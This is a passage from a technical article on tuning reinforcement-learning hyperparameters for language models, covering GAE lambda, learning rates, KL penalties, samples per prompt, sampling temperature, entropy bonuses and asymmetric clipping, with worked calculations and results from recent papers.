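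A change of about one part in 9,000 can matter because GAE multiplies λ thousands of times. If the critic's prediction errors are uncorrelated and equally large at every token, the variance of the first token's advantage is proportional to

$$
\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^{2k}=\frac{1-\lambda^{2n}}{1-\lambda^2}
$$

where *n* is the number of tokens. With *n* = 8,192, the sum is 8,192 at λ = 1 and about 3,750 at λ = 0.999888. The lower value thus removes over half of the variance while keeping 40 per cent of the direct signal. At λ = 0.95 the sum is only 10, but the direct signal is gone and everything depends on the critic. Shorter responses gain less from the same λ and also lose less. One of 2,000 tokens keeps 80 per cent of the final reward at its first token.

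A sweep over 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss this region. Venkatraman and colleagues note that several earlier comparisons tested λ = 1 only against values too low for the final reward to have much influence, and that the DeepSeek-R1 report compared only 0.95 and 1 for long responses. If λ = 1 beats 0.95, that shows 0.95 was too low for that critic and length, but a value in between might have done better. Even the 0.99 that worked best for Yuan and colleagues has a very different effect from 0.999888, because the final reward's weight halves every 69 tokens at 0.99 instead of every 6,188.

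Choosing λ from the length of the responses is therefore more informative. To retain a share *w* of the final reward over *n* tokens, λ should be *w* to the power 1/*n*. Keeping 40 per cent requires a λ of 0.995 for 200 tokens, 0.9991 for 1,000 and 0.99997 for 32,768. A sweep can cover the range by spacing the values of 1 − λ logarithmically, for example 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and 0. If response length changes a lot during training, a fixed λ will retain a different share of the final reward at the end of the run than at the start.

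The critic's accuracy is also worth measuring before lowering λ. One measure is explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the natural spread of the returns:

$$
\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}
$$

*R* is the observed return and *V* the critic's prediction. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic does no better than a constant. Critics that saw extra information had higher explained variance in all of Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, and the improvement tended to be largest where the policy also gained most. They suggest adjusting λ automatically as the critic becomes more accurate, but have not tested this. They did test a related method, which blends the critic's prediction with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. It starts with the average alone and gives the critic more weight as its predictions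 improve. At λ = 1, this method beat the ordinary critic on all four groups of tasks.

All these measurements of λ come from verifiable rewards and mostly from responses of thousands of tokens, so the best values may not carry over to RLHF. The bias in the critic's starting point probably does, because initialising the critic from the reward model is an RLHF practice, which van Niekerk and colleagues followed in their runs. A learned reward that gives long answers higher scores could hide the resulting pressure towards short ones. The decay depends only on the distance between a token and the reward. At λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, a score at the end of a 25-token sentence still reaches the first token with a weight of 0.29, so a low λ does far less harm when rewards arrive throughout the response than when a single score arrives at the end.

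## The learning rate

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the policy's parameters, while β, γ and λ mostly influence the direction. The two are separable because RLHF programs usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Leaving out a tiny constant and any weight decay, the update is

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}
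$$

where *m̂* is a running average of the gradient and *v̂* a running average of its square. Multiplying the whole loss by ten leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't lengthen the step. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about η per update. In the run of Glass and colleagues, with η at 10⁻⁶ and about 420 updates, few parameters can have moved by much more than 0.0004.

### What a step that is too large does

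A bad step is harder to recover from in RLHF than in supervised training, where the next batch comes from a fixed dataset and can correct it. In RLHF the policy writes the responses it will learn from next, so a step that damages the policy also damages the following batch. The reward model must then score text unlike its training data.

The critic makes this worse because it learned from the old policy's returns. Suppose a bad step lowers the average score from 0.6 to 0.2 while the critic still predicts 0.6. With γ and λ at 1 and no KL penalty, a response that scores 0.5 has an advantage of −0.1, so the update makes it less likely even though it is well above the policy's current average. Over unlimited samples a constant error like this would cancel out, but in a finite batch it adds noise. After a large improvement the error has the opposite sign, so nearly every sampled token has a positive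 advantage and the update makes whatever the policy happened to sample more likely.

Many PPO runs give the critic a higher learning rate than the policy, which helps the critic keep up with the policy's changes. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which uses verifiable rewards, sets the critic's rate at 9 or 18 times the policy's. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), which trains models on games of repeated choice, sets it at 10 times. These ratios are reported settings and did not come from comparing different ratios.

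Large steps also reduce entropy, the spread of the policy's output distribution. Suppose the reward for a prompt depends on one choice, and the policy picks the same option 90 per cent of the time. Eight samples then all pick that option in 43 per cent of cases. If an update raises the option's log-odds by 1, its probability becomes 96 per cent and all eight samples agree 73 per cent of the time. If the update raises them by 2, all eight agree 89 per cent of the time. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group with equal scores, so a policy that strongly favours the wrong option seldom gets a signal that would correct it.

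The KL divergence grows faster than the step. For a small parameter change Δ,

$$
\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta
$$

where the matrix *F*, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each parameter change alters the output distribution. Doubling the step therefore roughly quadruples the divergence that one update causes.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use fast KL growth as a sign that a trial is failing. They stop a run if its KL divergence rises by more than 15 per cent per step for five steps in a row, which at least doubles the divergence. They also stop it if the training reward falls by more than 10 per cent per step for five steps, or stays at zero that long. A relative limit on KL needs a grace period because the divergence starts at zero. A healthy policy moving away from its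 reference at constant speed would exceed the 15 per cent limit until about step 14.

### What else changes the effective step

PPO's clip ratio cannot make up for a learning rate that is too high. At the first gradient step on a batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the clip is inactive. If that step raises the log-odds of a token with positive advantage by 1, the token's probability can go from 0.10 to 0.23, past the limit of 0.12 set by ε = 0.2. The clipped loss does not pull it back, and because tokens share parameters, updates for other tokens can push it further. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) concludes for similar reasons that clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays near the old one.

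The more updates a run makes per batch, the further its parameters can move between rounds of sampling. One run in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* collects a batch of 1,024 and trains on 128 at a time, which makes eight updates. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a parameter can move by about 4 × 10⁻⁶ before new responses are sampled, eight times as far as with one update per batch.

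Larger batches allow a higher learning rate because their gradients are less noisy. If noise dominates, *N* updates move a parameter randomly by about η√*N*. Dividing a fixed set of *S* responses into batches of *B* gives *S*/*B* updates, so the random movement is about η√(*S*/*B*). Quadrupling the batch size halves this movement, so η can be doubled without exceeding the original amount. This argument ignores changes in the policy during training, so it only gives a starting point for a search.

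Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first updates, when Adam's running averages are based on few gradients and a new critic is least accurate. Many runs then lower the rate along a cosine curve. Gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of the gradient, mainly protects against sudden spikes. If it shrinks every gradient by the same factor, Adam cancels the effect because it divides by a running estimate of gradient size.

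### Three recent sweeps

All three sweeps used verifiable rewards. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, changing one setting at a time and keeping the rest at the values recommended by veRL, a widely used training library: a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a clip ratio of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Of the six settings they varied, the learning rate had the largest effect. Accuracy improved as the rate rose to 10⁻⁶ and declined above it. The other settings came from a recipe that uses 10⁻⁶, which may have given that rate an advantage.

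At 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a cosine schedule did better than a constant rate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller steps near the end of training, which avoid overshooting. A cosine schedule that decays to zero also has an average rate of half its peak. A peak of 2 × 10⁻⁶ therefore gives about as much total movement as a constant 10⁻⁶, so a learning rate reported without its schedule can be misleading by a factor of two.

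Lian compared 10⁻⁶ with a larger rate, using PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training was steadier at 10⁻⁶. At the larger rate, accuracy on GSM8K rose sooner and higher but fluctuated more, and entropy fell faster. Lian recommends the smaller rate for its stability, despite its lower accuracy. Two rates are too few to locate an optimum, and comparing them after a fixed number of steps favours the larger rate if the slower run is still improving.

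Lian varied the learning rate only for PPO, which weakens the paper's comparison of algorithms. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 48.4 per cent, PPO 50.3, GRPO 50.8, and DAPO without its prompt-filtering rule 53.3. If the test used the standard 1,319 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The half-point gap between PPO and GRPO is well within that error, and a different learning rate could plausibly reverse their order.

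*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports a sharper drop in models trained to answer questions about their own behaviour. In the task used for tuning, Llama-3.1-8B estimates how likely an edit to a prompt is to change its answer. The default reward is 1 minus the squared error of the estimate, plus a bonus for correct formatting. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

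| Change from the default | Score |
|---|---|
| None (rate 2 × 10⁻⁵, 16 samples per prompt, 10 epochs) | 0.70 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 |
| Reward only for predicting the right direction | 0.57 |
| 8 samples per prompt | 0.68 |
| 4 samples per prompt | 0.62 |
| 6 epochs | 0.68 |
| 2 epochs | 0.57 |
| DAPO | 0.67 |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 lowered the model's performance to chance. Zeng and colleagues conclude that performance is more sensitive to the learning rate and the reward than to moderate changes in epochs, samples or algorithm. The learning rate may also explain an apparent exception, the two-epoch run, which did as badly as the run with the cruder reward. The default run takes 200 steps for ten epochs, so two epochs take about 40 steps, fewer than the 50 steps of warm-up. If the warm-up was linear and its length didn't change, the two-epoch run never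 reached the full learning rate and had about 16 per cent of the default run's total movement. By the same estimate, the six-epoch run had about 60 per cent, and it lost only 0.02.

Apart from the learning rate, little in this set-up limited the size of an update. It used no KL penalty, clip ratio or gradient clipping, on the grounds that a bounded reward was enough to keep training stable. Training was stable at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but apparently not at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The sweep included no rate below 2 × 10⁻⁵ and no reported repeat runs, so it shows a steep drop somewhere between the two rates but does not identify the best rate.

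### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The 2 × 10⁻⁵ in that sweep is 20 times the common 10⁻⁶, but the two are not comparable because Zeng and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$
W=W_0+s\,BA
$$

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank (32 here). The scale *s* is fixed. *B* usually starts at zero so that training begins from the original model.

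The first update changes only *B*, because *B* starts at zero and this makes the gradient of *A* zero. Adam changes each entry of *B* by about η, so each entry of *W* changes by *s*η times a sum of 32 entries of *A* with mixed signs. If *s* is 1 and the entries of *A* are about 1/64 in size, that sum is about √32/64, or 0.09. In full fine-tuning, each entry of *W* would change by about η, so the adapter needs a learning rate about 11 times higher to change the weights by the same amount at first. This factor changes as *B* grows. It also depends on *s*, the rank and the starting values of *A*, so an adapter's learning rate is hard to interpret without them.

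This calculation explains why the best rates differ but does not give the size of the difference. Zeng and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, and comparing their rate with the rates in other papers would mix the effect of the adapter with differences in task, reward and algorithm.

### Model size and rates in use

A simple argument suggests that a larger model should need a smaller learning rate under Adam. Each unit in a layer adds up contributions from all its inputs, so if every weight moves by η in a helpful direction, a layer four times as wide changes its output about four times as much. Qwen2.5 7B has layers four times as wide as the 0.5B model's. Consistent with this argument, Chen and colleagues found that in some trials, rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave promising results on the smaller model but seemed to overfit the larger one.

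They also tested whether the small model could stand in for the large one when ranking settings. Across five random configurations, the rank correlation was 0.90, so the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Agreement that close would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. They report that unimportant settings such as the KL coefficient transfer better between model sizes than the learning rate and clip ratio do. Small-model results are therefore among the least reliable for the learning rate, the setting that most needs tuning.

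*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters at the same learning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁷. The researchers found this rate by starting low and doubling it as long as training sped up and performance didn't drop. The 70-billion model's layers are only twice as wide, so the argument above predicts a twofold difference in learning rate, which is just one step of this search. The larger model also used half the batch size. Both models could train at the shared rate, but it may not have been the best rate for both.

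Two more papers show how widely published learning rates vary. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) uses 10⁻⁶ for four algorithms on the same model, which seems to be a shared default rather than a rate tuned for each. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) trains Llama3-8B at 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning but at 5 × 10⁻⁸, 200 times lower, in PPO with a learned preference reward.

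| Work | Model size (billion parameters) | Reward | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass and colleagues | 3 to 14 | Learned | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Self-Rewarding PPO* (preference baseline) | 8 | Learned | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* | 7 | Verifiable | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *When Greedy Wins* | 3 and 7 | From the game | 10⁻⁶ |
| *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* | 8 and 70 | Varied | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
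| Zeng and colleagues (adapter) | 8 | Verifiable | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The learning rates in the two rows with learned rewards differ by a factor of 20 at similar model sizes. Neither rate is necessarily wrong, since the runs may differ in length, batch size and number of updates per batch.

### Tuning the learning rate together with β

The learning rate and β both limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but at different stages of a run. A simplified case shows how. Let the policy move a distance *x* in one direction, with the reward rising by *gx* and the KL divergence equal to ½*Fx*². Plain gradient ascent on the reward minus β times the divergence gives, after *t* steps,

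$$
x_t=\frac{g}{\beta F}\left(1-(1-\eta\beta F)^t\right)
$$

When ηβ*Ft* is well below 1, this is approximately η*gt*, which does not depend on β. The penalty is weak near the reference because its gradient is zero there. The policy settles towards *g*/(β*F*), which depends on β but not on η, only when ηβ*Ft* reaches about 1. The table shows the divergence in nats for *F* = 1, *g* = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

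| Steps | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.50 |

A tenfold change in β barely affects the divergence at 100 steps but changes it by a factor of 40 at 10,000 steps. A tenfold higher learning rate would produce nearly the same figures in a tenth of the steps. A sweep of β at a low learning rate can therefore make β look unimportant because the runs are too short for its effect to appear.

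This may be part of the reason Chen and colleagues saw little effect from KL coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005. Lian tested higher values with GRPO and found that accuracy was best at 0.0075 and 0.01, no better at lower values, and much worse at 0.04. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' whole range lies below Lian's best values.

A high β can also require a lower learning rate. In the formula, the policy overshoots the optimum and oscillates once ηβ*F* exceeds 1, and the oscillations grow without limit once it exceeds 2. Raising β to stabilise a run can therefore make it less stable. The controller that adjusts β during training is also too slow to help. In the five steps KL takes to double under Chen and colleagues' stopping rule, a controller limited to 2 per cent per update raises β by only about 10 per cent.

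Stopping early also limits the divergence. In the simplified case, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leads to almost the same result, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depended on the KL divergence a policy had reached. Choosing the best checkpoint after training has a similar effect. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* saves a checkpoint every ten steps and reports the one with the highest average score, so a run that later collapsed could still produce a good reported result. This procedure will make performance look less sensitive to the learning rate than final scores would.

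A joint search over the learning rate and β can start by doubling the learning rate until KL, entropy or reward becomes erratic, then vary β at two or three rates below that point. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence for every run shows whether a setting improved the policy or only changed the divergence at which training ended. If the curves for two learning rates coincide, the lower rate slows training without producing a better policy. If the higher rate gives less gold reward at the same divergence, the large steps are harming the policy, and a stronger penalty or an earlier stop won't fix that.

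## Exploration: samples per prompt, temperature and entropy

A policy learns only from the responses it samples, so a good answer that never appears in a batch has no effect on training. In many branches of RL, the exploration rate is the probability that an agent ignores its policy and takes a random action. Language-model training rarely uses one, because a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more would usually ruin the sentence. The policy explores through the randomness of its own sampling, which *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls passive exploration.

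In RLHF, "exploration rate" can refer to the number of samples per prompt, the sampling temperature and its cut-offs, or the weight of an entropy bonus. For example, Wu and colleagues chose an exploration frequency of 4 in their work on fine-grained feedback, and that value cannot be a probability.

### Samples per prompt

If each response succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. GRPO also needs at least one failure, since a group with identical rewards teaches it nothing. When rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of a mixed group is

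$$
1-p^n-(1-p)^n
$$

| Success rate *p* | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 10 | Mixed group of 5 | Mixed group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 99.9% | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

Doubling the group size almost doubles the share of useful groups on very hard prompts but makes little difference when the policy succeeds half the time. Very easy prompts produce as many wasted groups as very hard ones. Doubling the group size also makes the baseline steadier, because it cuts the random error in the group's mean by about 29 per cent.

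A team at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE measured the effect in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, all with verifiable rewards. The baseline used five samples per prompt and a KL penalty, and left out prompts that the model always or never solved.

| Change from the baseline | Average over 11 benchmarks |
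|---|---|
| None | 60.24 |
| Ten samples per prompt | 61.11 |
| No KL penalty | 60.07 |
| One update per batch instead of four | 59.65 |
| Prompts always or never solved put back | 59.89 |
| Only prompts solved less than half the time | 60.74 |

Using ten samples per prompt instead of five raised the score by 0.87 points and made training about 70 per cent longer. The team did not give the five-sample run the same extra time, so the gain may come partly from more computation. Over half of the gain comes from a single 30-question test, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 26.84 to 32.08. Training only on harder prompts raised the score by 0.5 points with no extra samples. Removing the KL penalty lowered it by 0.17 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The SFT model that the team used for its final RL run scored 60.99. If these trial runs also started from that model, only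 the ten-sample run improved on it.

Smaller groups tend to do worse in other work with verifiable rewards, but the gains from enlarging them shrink quickly. For a model that answers questions with a search tool, *Search-E1* (2026) reports a loss of 0.9 points when the group shrinks from five to three, and attributes it to groups that contain only successes or only failures. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) gives the same reason why GRPO improves with group size. On problems that combine images and text, *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 1 point when the group grows from five samples to eight, and only 0.2 points more at sixteen.

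Two studies of models that locate items on a computer screen disagree about the effect of group size, the number of samples per prompt. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), models trained with groups of 4, 8 and 32 scored within 0.2 points of each other, while in *GuirlVG* (2025) accuracy dropped substantially when the group grew from 6 to 8. The theory doesn't predict that drop, so it may be due to variation between runs or an interaction with batch size.

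The best group size also depends on the available compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Training with larger groups always produced more learning per prompt, but smaller groups did better when compute was scarce. Suppose a team can generate 80 responses on prompts with a success rate of 0.1. Sixteen groups of five yield an average of 6.6 groups with both successes and failures, compared with 5.2 for eight groups of ten. The policy therefore learns from more prompts with the smaller groups, but each advantage estimate is less accurate.

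A program can discard useless groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full, instead of enlarging every group. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LightningRL* for a diffusion language model with rewards for correctness and speed. They kept a group only if it included a correct answer and its responses differed enough in speed. Without this filter, training on GSM8K progressed more slowly and eventually collapsed.

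### Temperature and cut-offs

The policy computes a number *z*, called a logit, for every token *v* in its vocabulary. Sampling at temperature τ turns these logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$
\pi(v\mid s)=\frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}
$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature τ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ. If one token has a probability of 0.9 at τ = 1 and the only alternative has 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1. At τ = 0.5 the odds rise to 81 to 1, and the alternative's probability falls to 0.012. At τ = 1.5 the odds fall to about 4.3 to 1, and the alternative's probability rises to 0.188.

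A higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and the risk grows with the length of the response. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being nonsensical, 39 per cent of 500-token responses will contain at least one such token. At 0.5 per cent, 92 per cent will. Top-*k* sampling limits this risk by allowing only the *k* likeliest tokens, and top-*p* sampling by allowing only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. The policy then never samples the excluded tokens, so training cannot reinforce one that leads to a better answer. The probabilities in PPO's ratio must also account for the temperature and cut-offs, or the update will be based on a different distribution from the one that produced the samples.

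In *TAROT*, Park, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to write code, with unit tests as the reward. They drew eight samples per prompt and tested temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The best settings depended on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best temperature | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| MBPP | 0.7 | 0.05 |
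| CodeForces | not stated | 0.05 |

HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python problems, so even similar tasks can have different best settings. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, each worth 0.6 points, so small differences between settings could easily be chance. Its best values are also the highest temperature and the lowest β in the sweep, so the true optimum may lie outside the range tested. Park and colleagues chose β = 0.01 for their main experiments because it did best on their primary benchmarks. Their reported scores on those benchmarks therefore benefit from tuning on the test itself.

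In other sweeps with verifiable rewards, low temperatures mostly did worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to code. Entropy was steadier at the lower temperatures, but the model coded worse. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a temperature of 0.6 made early training unstable, while 1.2 was more stable. At low temperatures, a policy can sample nearly the same response every time, which leaves many groups without a learning signal.

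The temperature alone does not show how varied the samples are, since a model that is already confident needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) therefore proposes choosing the temperature by its effect on entropy, which for the next token is

$$
H=-\sum_v \pi(v\mid s)\log\pi(v\mid s)
$$

Its rule of thumb is to keep average entropy at about 0.3 after adjusting for temperature. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats. In its trials, training started at an entropy of about 0.15 with a temperature of 0.6, and at about 0.4 with a temperature of 1.0. These trials used one family of models and verifiable rewards, so the target may not suit other models or types of reward.

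The best sampling temperature may change during training or within a response. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) notes that the ranking of temperatures can change during training, and samples each prompt at several temperatures instead of one. *Let it Calm* (2025) lowers the temperature as the response goes on, because early tokens determine the approach and later ones mostly carry it out. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), the model learns to set its own temperature from the task reward, which reportedly works better than fixed or scheduled values. All three methods add hyperparameters.

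### Entropy collapse and the entropy bonus

Entropy usually falls during RL. The policy mostly samples tokens that are already likely, and when these receive more than the average reward, the update makes them even more likely. Entropy collapse occurs when the samples have almost no variety left, so drawing more of them produces almost nothing new. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and traced the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly at first, then levelled off as entropy fell. The model also became overconfident, and its probabilities became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

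An entropy bonus adds α*H* to the objective, where *H* is the policy's entropy and α sets the bonus's strength. It suits language models poorly because their vocabularies are so large. When the policy is certain of the next token, moving 1 per cent of the probability to one sensible alternative raises the entropy by 0.056 nats. Spreading the same 1 per cent evenly over 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at that position, raises it by 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times larger for nonsense than for a sensible alternative. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument and shows a case where an entropy bonus pushed the policy to a uniform distribution.

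This makes the entropy bonus's coefficient hard to choose. *What Broke & Why* reports trying a constant bonus in two versions of a training run. Entropy collapsed when the bonus was small and exploded when it was large. It concludes that no constant value is stable because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also reports that ordinary bonuses bring little gain, and computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens to exclude nonsensical ones.

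A moderate constant entropy bonus can still help, but a coefficient that suits one dataset may harm another. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on easy and hard mathematics problems with several coefficients. A stronger bonus raised accuracy on the hard problems and lowered it on the easy ones, but at a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and responses became much longer. Jin and colleagues found that constant coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 also reduced overconfidence.

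A controller can adjust the entropy bonus's coefficient during training, much as the KL controller adjusts β. In Jin and colleagues' version, the coefficient rises by a fixed amount at each step when entropy is below a threshold and falls by the same amount at each step when entropy is above it. The bonus is active only while entropy is below the threshold. They set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than without a bonus. This contradicts the simple view that a policy must lose entropy to improve.

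Higher entropy does not always accompany better performance, though. As the same model trained on mathematics, its entropy and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 0.63 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Entropy is useful as a warning of collapse, but it cannot replace a measure of quality.

### Asymmetric clipping

PPO's clip ratio also affects entropy, because it restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.01 gets no further gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops its increase. Asymmetric clipping, or Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit without changing the lower one. If a token started at 0.01 and reached the upper limit in ten successive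 batches, its probability would rise to 0.118 with an upper ε of 0.28, compared with 0.062 with an upper ε of 0.2.

Jin and colleagues found that an upper ε of 0.28 prevented the entropy collapse and raised entropy. Loosening the lower limit to 0.28 caused the strongest collapse, because it let rare tokens with negative advantages lose more probability. Tightening the lower limit to 0.12 kept entropy higher than the default settings did. These results agree with the theory and experiments of Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. The title is consistent with them because it describes the effect of clipping, and a higher upper limit makes clipping at that end rarer.

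The clip limits affect entropy only when a run makes more than one update per batch. Additional updates make entropy rise or fall faster, and the clip limits determine the direction. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates and found that more updates raised the training reward but improved average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than 1 point.

Zhang and colleagues compared asymmetric clipping with their adaptive entropy bonus, which adjusts to keep entropy at a fixed fraction of its initial value and is stronger on hard questions. They also tested Clip-Cov, which limits updates on tokens whose probability and advantage are both high. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and pass@32, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

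| Method | 4B: accuracy | 4B: pass@32 | 8B: accuracy | 8B: pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 24.8% | 61.5% | 33.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 45.3% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| GRPO with adaptive bonus | 51.1% | 72.5% | 55.4% | 76.0% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the larger model's accuracy by 13 points without increasing the share of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Clip-Higher helped the larger model much more than the smaller one. The adaptive bonus did best on average, but it beat Clip-Cov by at most 1 point in accuracy, so the results are stronger evidence for controlling entropy than for any particular method of doing so.

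### How β affects exploration

A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. Writing out the divergence gives

$$
-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]
$$

The second term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, a safeguard that a plain entropy bonus lacks. In the earlier example, suppose the reference model gives each of the 150,000 tokens a probability of 10⁻⁹. Spreading 1 per cent of the probability over them raises the entropy by 0.175 nats but lowers the second term by 0.207, so the penalty discourages it.

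If the objective includes both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on whole responses, the best policy is

$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)
$$

The bonus therefore weakens the reward's effect and also flattens the reference model, as raising its temperature to (α + β)/β would. When α equals β, that temperature is 2, and reference odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. When β is zero, the reference model disappears from the formula, and all responses with the same reward become equally likely, including gibberish that ends in the right answer. This may be one reason a constant bonus is so delicate in recipes without a KL penalty.

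Removing the KL penalty also removes its entropy term, so clipping or some other control has to maintain diversity. DAPO, which has no KL penalty, raises the upper clip limit. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's diversity, but an excellent answer stays rare if the reference model almost never gives it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) criticizes the token-level penalty for this, but acknowledges that the penalty reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

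β can also partly offset a small group. Lian compared groups of two, four and eight on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that training fluctuated most with two. The paper suggests raising β to compensate. This limits how far noisy updates can carry the policy, but the advantages remain just as inaccurate. In the TAROT sweep, HumanEval scores were highest with the most random sampling and the weakest penalty, and MBPP scores with less random sampling and a stronger penalty. Since the two settings affect the same thing, a sweep of one at a fixed value of the other may give a misleading optimum.

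### Exploration with a learned reward

All the measurements of group size, temperature, entropy and clipping above come from training with verifiable rewards. They apply only partly to RLHF, because a learned reward model gives continuous scores that are sometimes wrong.

Continuous scores rarely tie, so almost every GRPO group provides some signal, and the argument about mixed groups mostly no longer applies. But dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in score, just as it magnifies a slight discount for length. A prompt on which all the responses are equally good therefore adds noise instead of nothing. More samples make the baseline more accurate but do not correct the reward model's mistakes.

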